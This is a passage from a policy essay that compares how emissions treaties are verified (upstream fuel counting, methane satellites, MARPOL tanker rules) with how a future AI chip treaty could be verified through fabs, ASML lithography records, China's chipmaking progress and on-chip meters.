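The number of sources does not explain this ranking, since fossil fuels have more than a billion. The other three differ from fossil fuels because nothing that people buy and weigh determines how much gas escapes. Methane from a cow depends on its feed, and US officials estimate the total by sorting cattle by region, age and breeding status. Nitrous oxide from a fertilised field depends on the soil and the weather. Emissions from a cleared forest depend on how much carbon the trees held. The large gap in the HFC-23 figures, which may come mostly from a few chemical plants, also shows that having few sources does not guarantee accurate estimates.

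Fuel records can be wrong too. In 2015 China's revised energy statistics showed that it had been burning up to 17% more coal a year than it had reported. A national economic census had found gaps in the data, especially from small companies, so the number of coal users did matter there. In the same year, Zhu Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* that Chinese coal contained less carbon than the standard method assumed, which lowered their estimate of China's 2013 emissions by 14%. The two errors partly cancelled out by luck, which a treaty with tight limits could not rely on.

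Outsiders would also struggle to catch such an error by measuring the air. Atmospheric scientists could trace CFC-11 to eastern China because it has no natural sources. But plants and soils absorb and release more than ten times as much carbon dioxide each year as people emit by burning fuel. A country's fossil emissions are therefore hard to distinguish from this large and changing background, whether they come from one chimney or millions.

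Dannenmaier and Cohen (2000), in *Promoting meaningful compliance with climate change commitments*, considered the reliance on estimates the most critical challenge in verifying climate commitments. For fossil fuels this seems too pessimistic, because estimating emissions from the weight of coal is more accurate than measuring them with sensors on millions of chimneys would be. They are more persuasive in warning that sending trained inspectors could be prohibitively expensive where records and equipment are widely scattered. But that cost would arise only if inspectors had to visit the places where people burn fuel.

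### A few thousand taxpayers

Metcalf and Weisbach asked where the US government could most cheaply collect a tax on carbon. Fossil fuels produced about 80% of American greenhouse gas emissions in 2006, and far fewer people and companies handle each fuel before it reaches customers than afterwards.

| Fuel | Where people burn it | Where a government could count it |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 247 million registered vehicles, plus other users | 146 refineries |
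| Coal | 1,470 generating units at power stations, plus industry | 1,438 mines |
| Natural gas | Homes, businesses and power stations | 530 large processing plants, or the 500 largest gas producers |

The United States had almost 450,000 gas wells, but the 500 largest operators accounted for more than 93% of production. Imported gas entered through only 55 places. An earlier version of the paper estimated that a tax collected from fewer than 3,000 taxpayers could cover about 80% of US emissions, and Metcalf and Weisbach thought coverage could rise to almost 90% at a modest extra cost. The tax could be extended to cement, for example, which was made at 116 American plants. A later US Treasury analysis, published in Tax Notes' *Treasury OTA Report Says Carbon Tax Would Allow for 'Tax Swap'*, also concluded that a tax within the supply chain could cover essentially all emissions from burning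 fossil fuels.

In the earlier example of diffuse emitters, 3,000 visits a year to two million sites had a 0.14% chance of catching a single cheat. The refineries, mines and large gas plants in the table add up to about 2,100 sites, so the same 3,000 visits would reach all of them and raise the chance to 90%. Nearly all the benefit comes from oil and gas, since there are about as many coal mines as coal generating units.

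A state would find it hard to hide a mine or refinery large enough to matter. Concealing a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would mean hiding about 450,000 tonnes of coal, or roughly 50 lorry loads every day. But many small illegal mines could together produce that much coal, and the government itself might not know about all of them.

Still, 2,100 sites in one country is a lot for an international inspectorate, since the IAEA has fewer than that under safeguards worldwide. Fossil fuels have fewer producers than users, but more producers than enriched uranium or advanced chips.

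### Who produces the carbon

Emissions look more concentrated when counted by company. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* traces emissions to the producers of oil, gas, coal and cement by multiplying each company's output by the carbon each unit releases. Most of the production figures come from the companies themselves. In 2024, 32 companies accounted for more than half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement, down from 38 five years earlier. All 166 active producers in the database accounted for 80%.

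According to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*, the number of companies responsible for half of these emissions fell from 36 in 2023 to 32 in 2024. Mergers explain part of the increasing concentration, but the largest producers have also been expanding. Saudi Aramco accounted for the largest share, 4.3% of the world total, followed by Coal India and China's CHN Energy, with 3.9% each.

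These counts make inspection look easier than it would be. Coal India runs about 300 mines, and the database treats all of China's cement makers as a single producer. The number of firms is more useful to a negotiator, who has to persuade their owners. Governments own most of the biggest firms, including all of the top ten emitters in 2024, when state-owned companies accounted for more than half of world emissions.

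### Why climate agreements leave producers alone

Climate agreements count emissions in the country that burns the fuel. If Australia exports coal to Japan, the carbon dioxide from burning it is counted in Japan's figures. Australia counts only its own emissions from mining and moving the coal. A country can therefore meet its target while producing more fuel for export.

Difficulty in counting does not explain this choice, because officials already tax, weigh and license fuel, and many American states were collecting taxes from gas producers when Metcalf and Weisbach wrote. Where a tax is collected also does not change who finally pays it, because refineries pass the cost on to drivers.

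Metcalf and Weisbach wrote in 2009 that no existing carbon pricing scheme worked upstream, and they suggested political reasons. The European Union's scheme applied to power stations and large factories, possibly to keep out transport, which already paid high fuel taxes. Regulating these plants also let politicians give free permits to companies that might otherwise have blocked the law. Upstream schemes have since proved workable. New Zealand brought fuel suppliers into its emissions trading scheme in 2010, and California did the same in 2015.

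An international limit on production would face stronger opposition. At the COP30 climate conference in November 2025, more than 80 countries supported a plan to move away from fossil fuels. InfluenceMap reports that Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and India were among the countries that blocked it. States control 17 of the 20 largest producers in the database, and Irish Examiner's *Only 32 fossil fuel firms account for half of world’s CO2 emissions* links those states to the opposition. Climate conferences normally decide by consensus, so a few producers can stop an agreement. Hoechst and Solvay made a deal on CFCs easier by changing sides, but the concentration of production among a few producers helps opponents when the largest ones refuse to change position.

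Oil producers such as Saudi Arabia have far more to lose than DuPont had, because oil usually provides more than half of the Saudi government's revenue. DuPont's skill in chemistry also helped it make the replacement gas, whereas Saudi Aramco has no comparable advantage in solar panels or batteries.

Substitutes for fossil fuels exist, and solar and wind power are often cheaper than new coal plants. But customers have to replace power stations, cars and furnaces to use them, whereas a refrigerator maker only had to redesign its product for a new gas. Some industries, such as aviation and steel, still have few affordable options. Governments' plans also show how far they are from accepting a production limit. According to the *Production Gap Report 2025*, which InfluenceMap cites, governments plan to produce over 120% more fossil fuel in 2030 than a 1.5°C limit on warming would allow. Researchers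 could calculate this gap because the production plans were available.

### What satellites could detect by 2026

Methane from oil and gas sites is harder to verify because it leaks without anyone selling or weighing it. Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks* reports that official estimates of these leaks were too low for years. Measurements by companies and satellites have begun to replace estimates, and now cover a third of the industry's methane. The 153 companies in a UN reporting partnership produce 42% of the world's oil and gas.

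In 2023 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched the Methane Alert and Response System, which looks for large plumes in satellite data and notifies governments and companies. It uses AI to help analyse the images (UNRIC, *AI helping UN detect methane emissions*, 2026). The satellites detect methane by the sunlight it absorbs, so they work poorly at night, through cloud and over most water.

The smallest leak a satellite can find depends on its instrument. A European sensor that maps the whole world daily can usually identify only sources releasing roughly ten tonnes an hour or more. Planet Labs' Tanager satellite, whose data UNEP is adding to its alert system, can detect as little as 100 kg an hour at a single facility, according to OneStop ESG. A leak of that size would release 876 tonnes if it continued for a year, about as much as 9,000 cows produce. Cattle were the largest source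 of American methane in the figures that Metcalf and Weisbach used, and satellites cannot check an ordinary farm. *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) reports that UNEP's team planned to extend the alerts to coal and waste sites during 2026.

By October 2025 UNEP had sent more than 3,500 alerts to 33 countries. The share that received a response had risen from 1% to 12% in a year. A response may be only an acknowledgement, and OGN News reports 25 documented cases in which someone acted to reduce the emissions. That is fewer than one for every 100 alerts, though several alerts can concern the same leak. Sam Baker reports in *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* that 41 large sources in 11 countries had stopped emitting by 2026. Together they had released about 1.2 million tonnes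 of methane since early 2023.

In June 2026 UNEP and Bloomberg Philanthropies announced a plan to help countries raise their response rate to 80% by 2030, a level only ten had reached. The International Energy Agency's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* sets out a five-step procedure for governments that want to respond but may not know how. The leaking sites are large and officials receive their locations in the alerts, but too few governments act on them.

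Carbon dioxide is harder to see from space because the air already contains so much of it. NASA's OCO-2 satellite has measured plumes from individual power stations, but only from very large stations near its track, which is about 10 km wide. Climate TRACE, a coalition of research groups and companies, publishes emissions estimates for individual plants, ships and other sources. For some power stations, it uses software that detects steam or smoke in satellite images, estimates how much the plant was running and calculates the emissions. These estimates can reveal a plant that a government has left out of its reports, but they are too uncertain to prove that the government has exceeded a limit by a few per cent.

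### Two rules for the same oil tankers

The political scientist Ronald Mitchell found the closest thing to a controlled experiment on these questions in the rules against oil pollution at sea. Until the 1950s, tankers that had delivered their cargo filled some tanks with seawater for stability and washed out others. About 0.4% of the cargo had stuck to the tanks, and crews discharged it with the water before the next port. According to Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, this came to 400 tonnes on an average voyage, and all tankers together released a million tonnes or more a year.

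The international treaty MARPOL tackled this in two ways. The first was to limit what captains could discharge. Within 50 miles of land, discharged water could leave no visible oil. Farther out, a tanker could release no more than 60 litres of oil per mile, and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over the whole voyage. For a tanker that carried 100,000 tonnes, the voyage limit was under 7 tonnes, compared with the usual 400.

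MARPOL also required equipment on large tankers. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so it never mixes with oil, and crude oil washing systems clean the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated ballast tanks, and later ones needed both.

Captains commonly broke the discharge limits, but by the early 1990s well over 90% of large tankers had the required equipment. Mitchell, in *Regime Design Matters*, argues that the rules themselves caused the difference in compliance, since both applied to the same countries in the same period and owners had strong financial reasons to break both. The separate tanks cost about $5 million per ship and added $1,500 to each voyage. Careful discharge procedures could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage, but if the tanker's owner was independent, much of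 that saving went to the company that owned the cargo.

The discharge limits were hard to enforce. A pilot might see a slick but could not measure how many litres a ship had released per mile, and outside the coastal zone only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute. Inspectors at a loading port could presume a violation if a tanker arrived with clean tanks, but oil-exporting countries had little reason to delay their customers.

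An owner who wanted to avoid the equipment rules needed help from the shipyard that built the tanker and the classification society that certified it. Classification societies are private organisations that inspect ships during and after construction, and insurers rely on their certificates. The treaty also requires surveys before a tanker enters service and whenever its pollution certificate is due for renewal, according to the EPA, the US environmental regulator. Any port could check the equipment and detain a ship that lacked it. Mitchell (1994) concludes in *Heterogeneities at Two Levels* that the regime prevented most violations and deterred the rest.

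The number of tankers was the same for both rules, so it cannot explain why owners obeyed one and captains broke the other. Someone who thinks treaties are easier to verify when there are few producers could still count this case as evidence. Each tanker makes many voyages but is built only once, and about a dozen large classification societies certified most of the world's fleet. Like upstream control, the equipment rules moved the checks to a place with fewer people and better records.

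Mitchell's comparison covers only one pair of rules in one industry. The two compliance rates also come from different kinds of evidence, because shipping registers list a tanker's equipment, while most discharges at sea leave no record. Pressure from the United States may also have helped the equipment rules succeed. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, describes how the United States replaced Britain as the leading advocate of strict rules and had much more power to influence other countries. That pressure better explains why shipping states accepted the expensive equipment than why they then ignored the discharge limits in the same treaty.

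Crews may not use the equipment properly, and ships can still discharge oily waste from their engine rooms. A 2002 OECD report cites an estimate that ships illegally discharged more than eight times as much oil each year in routine operations as the *Exxon Valdez* spilled in 1989. GAO's *Marine Pollution* (2000) counts almost 2,400 confirmed cases of foreign commercial ships illegally discharging oil, garbage or other harmful substances in US coastal waters from 1993 to 1998. Both figures include many ships that were not tankers, so they do not contradict Mitchell, but they show how much pollution can continue after nearly everyone has complied with an equipment rule.

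### How much the number of sources explains

Canada's experience under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, shows that detecting excess emissions does not ensure compliance. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. Its own reports showed that they were about 17% above the 1990 level in 2009, and it announced its withdrawal in December 2011. More accurate figures would not have kept Canada in the treaty.

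Who suffers from a violation may also matter more than how many people commit it. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai 2002) argues that monitoring arrangements depend mainly on whether victims can easily detect a violation and whether their governments share their interest in exposing it. A farmer cannot tell from a drought which country exceeded its carbon target, but people harmed by ozone loss could not identify an illegal CFC plant either, so Dai's argument does little to explain why the ozone treaty achieved more.

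Fossil fuels and industry produce about two-thirds of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, measured by their effect on the climate. For most of that share, the number of emitters adds little to the difficulty of checking, because governments can count the fuel before it reaches them. The number matters more in farming and land use, where governments can't work out emissions from the sales of a small group of suppliers. Even there, a few large farms would be hard to monitor if their emissions kept changing with the soil and the weather.

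The number of producers probably matters more than the number of emitters, though mainly in negotiations. A few companies could shift the CFC talks, but an agreement on fossil fuel production would need the consent of dozens of states, several of which depend on the income. If those states agreed to a limit, inspectors would still have to check thousands of mines, wells and refineries. That would be expensive, but much easier than persuading the states to sign.

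## How long advanced chipmaking will stay in few hands

Advanced chip fabs are still few, unlike oil wells and coal mines, which are spread across dozens of countries. But a treaty on AI chips might take years to negotiate and would have to work for many years after that. In that time, companies could build fabs in more countries, China could complete its own supply chain, or AI developers could stop needing the most advanced chips. New American fabs would give inspectors only a few more sites to check, but a switch to older kinds of chips could give them several times as many.

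### New fabs in allied states

The United States, Japan and South Korea all support the building of new fabs, mostly by companies that already make advanced chips. TSMC began volume production in Arizona in late 2024 and has since announced plans for six fabs there. Samsung is building in Texas, and Intel in Arizona and Ohio. In South Korea, Samsung and the memory maker SK Hynix each plan several fabs at Yongin, south of Seoul.

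| Project | Owner | New to advanced chips? | Start date first announced | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | TSMC | No | 2024 | Volume production began in late 2024 |
| Taylor, Texas | Samsung | No | 2024 | Samsung postponed the start to 2026 |
| Ohio | Intel | No | 2025 | Intel postponed the start to 2030–31 |
| Chitose, Japan | Rapidus | Yes | 2027 | Rapidus showed prototype transistors in July 2025 |

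Rapidus would add an owner of advanced fabs, and Terafab, which Elon Musk announced in 2026 to supply chips for Tesla and other uses, might add another. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, compared Terafab's likely demand to that of plants making millions of wafers a month (Zafar, 2026, *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*). Terafab is unlikely to reach that size soon. All of TSMC's fabs together could process about 1.4 million wafers a month in 2024, and Intel and Samsung, despite decades of experience, took years longer than planned to open single sites.

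More advanced fabs would not make a complete list of them much harder to keep, because they would still buy their EUV machines from ASML. After Americans questioned whether ASML had illegally sent one to China, the company listed 314 machines in operation and 26 retired, with none in mainland China, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉* (2026). ASML's CEO, Fouquet, said the company knows where each machine is and how it is running.

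The list comes from the seller, so inspectors would want to check the machines in person. A team that inspected two each working day could cover 314 in about eight months. ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025 and expects to deliver about 65 in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). At 80 a year, the number in operation would roughly double by the end of 2030, and two or three teams could still inspect them all every year.

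The new sites would change the politics more. Inspectors would depend less on Taiwan, whose unusual legal status complicates any treaty, but they would need access to more plants in the United States. China would probably insist on that access, and the US government could no longer treat fab inspections as happening mainly abroad.

### China's lithography machines

China's most advanced fabs rely on immersion DUV machines, which focus light more sharply by passing it through a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer. Fouquet says ASML has had close to 100% of the Chinese lithography market for nearly 30 years.

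China has begun to make its own immersion machines. Killian (2026), in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, traces the news to a July report by the technology publication The Information, which said that a state-backed organisation in Shanghai had brought several development teams together. Production is still small. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts it at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

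The Chinese machines also contain foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Huawei is funding lithography suppliers and helping them get their machines into fabs. SMIC and Huawei are testing the leading model, which the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng helped develop. Its projection lenses come from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the lenses were taken from used ASML machines, each new Chinese machine would use up an imported one, so China could not make many more this way.

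China also has a large stock of imported machines. *ASML* (2026), from the Hungarian technology site HardverFokusz.hu, reports that Chinese companies spent about $13 billion on DUV machines in 2024 and 2025, and cites estimates that they have stockpiled more than 300. At five a year, Chinese manufacturers would need 60 years to make that many. If they doubled that output every year, they would have made about 315 by the end of 2031.

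Inspectors could trace the imported machines through the sellers' records but would need other ways to find the domestic ones. Even if domestic output doubled every year, domestic machines would make up under 2% of the total at the end of 2026, about 10% at the end of 2028 and about half at the end of 2031, counting only the 300 stockpiled machines and new domestic ones. Inspectors who began soon could therefore start with a fairly complete list of machines, then monitor the Chinese toolmakers as they expanded.

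The prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, which Reuters revealed in December 2025, had not made any chips by August 2026, according to James. In October, Huawei published a summary of a press meeting at which Richard Yu, a senior executive, said China was developing EUV machines but still relied on DUV. *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026) describes Huawei's alternative, which shortens the wiring inside a chip by abandoning the usual flat layout. Yu's remarks confirm that China is working on EUV, but he did not say how much of that work Huawei was doing.

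A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source at an industry fair the same month. Many reports said it was three to five years from mass production. That estimate came from staff at the fair, who also said that 90% of the system was made in China. The Shanghai Observer quoted them in an article that 华尔街见闻 reprinted as *上观：中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%*. Both claims concern only the light source, and an EUV machine also needs extremely accurate mirrors and equipment to position the wafer.

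Langdao's website lists an EUV light source that produces more than 15 watts and can run continuously for over 100 hours. According to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026), nobody has verified whether this was the model displayed in Shanghai. ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026). A machine that exposes 125 wafers an hour with 250 watts would expose only seven or eight with 15. A commercial source also has to run reliably for months, and 100 hours is about four days.

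Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that announcements like Langdao's are partly meant to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. Another Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, says state-backed projects also need to show results to attract funding.

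### How many AI chips China can make

China can make AI chips without EUV. According to Killian, SMIC has used ASML's DUV machines, exposing the same layer several times, to make chips with a smaller gate pitch (the distance between neighbouring transistors) than Intel's newest processors, though at far greater expense. The Kirin 9030 Pro, which SMIC made for Huawei's phones, was the most advanced chip produced in China when it came out in late 2025. *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) cites an assessment that the chip performed about as well as the processor in a three-year-old leading Android phone.

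Each extra exposure adds another chance of ruining the chip. Suppose a chip has ten very fine layers, and each needs either one EUV exposure or four DUV exposures. The table shows how many chips still work if every exposure ruins the same share of them. The numbers are invented, and real fabs lose chips in many other ways.

| Chips ruined by each exposure | Survive with EUV (10 exposures) | Survive with DUV (40 exposures) |
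|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 67% |
| 3% | 74% | 30% |

A fab can therefore manage without EUV if it controls each step very well, but slightly worse control ruins most of its chips. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's latest AI processors worked, up from 20% a year earlier. SMIC does not publish its yields, so outsiders have to infer them from such reports and from how many chips Huawei sells.

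Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate from the number and performance of the chips each company makes that Huawei produces roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei's products to improve substantially by 2030 but think the company is unlikely to catch up, because export controls restrict the main ways it could expand.

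If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with the recent world trend, Huawei's would have to grow about 5.6-fold a year to match it by the end of 2030. Even matching it by the end of 2034 would take about 3.7-fold growth a year.

Even so, Huawei's present output could matter to a treaty. If Nvidia supplies 60% of the 33 million H100-equivalents that companies are on course to add in 2026, Huawei would add about 0.8 million. That is more than the median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It would equip four data centres of the average size in Liang's count of the world's largest, or 50,000 clusters at the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s. A strict agreement would therefore have to cover Chinese fabs from the start.

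In September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said that chip production was too tight to meet even Chinese demand, according to the Taiwanese news report *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (三立新聞網, 2026). Huawei brought forward its next training chip to early 2027 but cut the system that would use it from a planned 15,488 chips to 4,096. Experts attributed the cut to shortages of manufacturing capacity and high-bandwidth memory.

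China has been short of high-bandwidth memory since December 2024, when the United States restricted exports of it to China. In September 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT, China's main maker of this memory, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for about 250,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, which need eight stacks each. Huawei has also announced its own memory.

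Chinese chips could still take over their home market. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect domestic suppliers to reach that 90% share, with Huawei and Cambricon gaining most. The forecast partly reflects American and Chinese restrictions on Nvidia, so it does not show that Chinese chips are nearly as good as Nvidia's. But the fewer American chips China buys, the less inspectors at fabs in Taiwan or Arizona can learn about Chinese computing power.

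### Forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

Forecasts of China's progress differ widely, and several come from people with a commercial interest in the subject. The table includes earlier forecasts to show how accurate such predictions have been.

| Date | Who | Forecast or estimate | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Press reports on SMEE, a Chinese toolmaker | An immersion DUV machine by the end of 2021 | Small-scale Chinese production reported in July 2026 |
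| April 2021 | Peter Wennink, then head of ASML | China would make everything itself in 15 years if shut out | Undecided until 2036 |
| December 2024 | Fouquet | China is 10–15 years behind | He gave the same figure in November 2026 |
| June 2025 | Jeffrey Kessler, US export control official | Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 | The market researcher IDC counted about 800,000 shipped |
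| December 2025 | Chinese government target, according to Reuters | Working chips from the EUV prototype by 2028 | None by August 2026; people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic |
| September 2026 | A Zeiss manager | China is about 15 years behind | Too early to say |
| September 2026 | Somala and Bye | Huawei will probably not catch Nvidia by 2030 | Too early to say |
| October 2026 | Langdao staff | EUV light source in mass production in 3–5 years | Too early to say |

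The Zeiss estimate appears in *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026), a German financial news report. Both that estimate and Fouquet's describe how far behind China is, not how long it will take to catch up. Catching up could take less time than the gap, because a country can often copy a known technology faster than others invented it, or more, because its rivals keep advancing. Fouquet's estimate has not changed in two years. China may have advanced about as fast as the leaders, or a range of 10 to 15 years may be too broad to show any change.

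Chinese chipmaking machines have tended to arrive later than expected. The immersion machine was more than four years late, and Ahn says he has not yet heard of mass production with another DUV machine that China announced a few years ago. The American estimate of Huawei's chip output, however, was too low, perhaps by a factor of four. Huawei's stock of TSMC dies may explain much of the difference, and Kessler and IDC may have counted slightly differently.

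These few cases suggest that Chinese companies have replaced foreign machines more slowly than announced, but have been better than American officials expected at making chips with the machines they already had. That matters for a treaty because China could make a significant number of AI chips long before it had a supply chain independent of ASML.

Fouquet's forecasts also support his business interests. He argues that selling China older DUV machines keeps it dependent on Western equipment, while cutting it off would make it work harder to build its own. The models ASML still sells there are based on a 2015 design. 凤凰网's *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Congress was considering adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The act would press the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their controls, and would restrict immersion DUV machines and their servicing.

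ASML's finance chief warned that the act would speed up China's development of rival machines (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). The company expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, so it has an obvious reason to oppose the act, but it may still be right about the long-term effect. In the next few years, a ban on servicing would probably reduce Chinese output, because fabs would struggle to maintain hundreds of complicated machines without the manufacturer's help.

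### Whether AI will keep needing the best chips

Leading-edge chipmaking could stay concentrated but become less useful to inspectors if developers can build powerful AI with fewer or older chips. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell much faster than that average, dropping 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

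This is the cost of using a model, so it does not directly show how many chips developers need to train one. Prices also fall because chips improve and sellers compete. Earlier estimates suggest that training requirements have fallen more slowly. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year.

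Suppose developing a dangerous capability takes 10,000 H100s today. The table shows how quickly that number would fall at each rate, taking the slower rate as threefold.

| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | After three years | Falls below 16 H100s after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3,333 | 1,111 | 370 | About 6 years |
| 13-fold | 769 | 59 | 5 | About 2.5 years |

Parties to an agreement with a fixed limit would therefore need to lower it regularly. Ansari raises a similar problem with the EU AI Act, which presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 calculations pose a systemic risk. The act allows officials to change this number but contains no formula for doing so. Running at a realistic 4 × 10^14 calculations a second each, 10,000 H100s could do that much training in about a month, while 16 would need about 50 years. If better methods cut the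 number of calculations needed 1,000-fold, the 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about 18 days.

More efficient methods may not reduce demand for chips among developers of the most powerful models. So far, these developers have used better methods to train larger models rather than to buy fewer chips. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months. A company with many chips will usually beat one with equally efficient methods and few chips, so competition keeps demand high. ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still could not keep up with demand from AI, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales* (2026).

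Developers often train a small model partly on the answers of a large one, so the small model's low cost doesn't include the cost of training the large one. A rule that restricted the largest training runs could slow the development of both.

Older chips can replace newer ones, but less efficiently. If a data centre has a fixed supply of electricity and its chips do half as many calculations per unit of energy, it can do only half as much training in a given time. The operator also has to connect more chips, which then spend more time exchanging data. Huawei is trying to make up for slower chips by linking thousands of them into one system. With enough power, memory and fast connections, such a system could also work for large training runs.

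How much this matters depends on the treaty's goal. If governments want to stop anyone from building models far better than today's best, the fabs that make the best chips will probably remain important for years. If they want to stop everyone from gaining a particular capability, they would eventually have to control chips already sold and chips from much older fabs. These older fabs are far more numerous than the advanced ones, and include many of the 44 wafer fabs that TrendForce counted in China.

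### The timelines side by side

Ansari is concerned that on-chip meters may arrive only after chipmaking has spread. This concern rests on an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the meters, and another 4 years to get them into enough chips. If the companies started in late 2026, they would finish between mid-2032 and late 2034. Waiting until the end of 2028 would delay this to between mid-2034 and late 2036.

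ASML's history gives a rough guide to how long Chinese EUV might take. The company built its first prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines reached the market in 2019. China had its prototype by early 2025, so at the same pace it would start commercial production in 2043. At twice the pace, it would do so in 2034. China has the advantage of knowing that the method works and has hired former ASML engineers, but ASML could buy parts from specialists worldwide.

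| Development | When | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors start work at known fabs | Within a year of an agreement | Scher and Thiergart, assuming strong political support |
| First working chips from China's EUV prototype | 2028–2030 | Government target, and people close to the project |
| Chinese EUV light source in mass production | 2029–2031 | Langdao staff |
| A capability that takes 10,000 H100s today needs fewer than 16 | 2029–2032 | The illustrative calculation above |
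| On-chip meters in wide use | 2032–2034 | Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari |
| Chinese EUV machines in commercial use | 2034–2043 | ASML's pace, or twice that |

If these dates are right, on-chip meters could be widespread shortly before China could mass-produce chips with its own EUV machines. But the margin is small at the early end of the range, and China would already be making many AI chips with DUV machines. Those chips would need meters too.

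Under a strict treaty, the meters might take more than four years to spread, because old chips without them stay important for longer when production falls. The governments that most wanted to limit AI would therefore wait longest for meters that could help them check the limit.

A simpler version might be ready sooner, because engineers could adapt the counters that already record calculations and data transfers on Nvidia's H100. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach but also the easiest for a determined state to defeat, because the counters were designed for finding faults and can be reached through the chip's built-in software. They might be good enough for a company that cooperates with its regulator, but probably not for a treaty between rivals.

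Inspectors could begin inspecting factories while ASML's records still cover nearly all the important lithography machines, and use that time to list the fabs and toolmakers. If they waited until the mid-2030s, they might first have to find several hundred Chinese machines that had never appeared in those records.

### What would change these dates

The clearest sign of a separate Chinese supply chain would be an AI chip that SMIC mass-produced on Chinese lithography machines with Chinese lenses. An outside laboratory such as TechInsights could take the chip apart and identify SMIC's process, but it would probably need information from inside the fab to learn which machine had printed it. If China increased its production of immersion lithography machines from five a year to several dozen by 2028, it would have a separate supply chain sooner. If it was still making fewer than ten a year by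 then, it would probably depend on its imported machines well into the 2030s.

Working chips from the Shenzhen EUV prototype, or an EUV light source that runs at around 250 watts for months, would make 2034 more plausible than 2043. Another exhibition model with a higher percentage of Chinese parts would be much weaker evidence. A completely different way of printing fine patterns could invalidate all these estimates, as the centrifuge did for uranium enrichment.

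High-bandwidth memory could change how many AI chips China makes sooner than any new lithography machine could. If CXMT or Huawei could make tens of millions of stacks a year, SMIC's capacity and yields would become the main limits on Chinese output. If memory stayed scarce, better yields at SMIC would leave Huawei with processors it could not finish.

If a Chinese company trained a model as good as the best American ones entirely on chips from SMIC's DUV lines, advanced chips would look less necessary, and inspectors would have to give older fabs much more attention. Advanced chips would also look less necessary if a series of leading models were trained with less computing power than their predecessors. On-chip meters would look more likely to arrive by 2032 if a major chip company built a working prototype by 2028 and let hostile experts try to break it.
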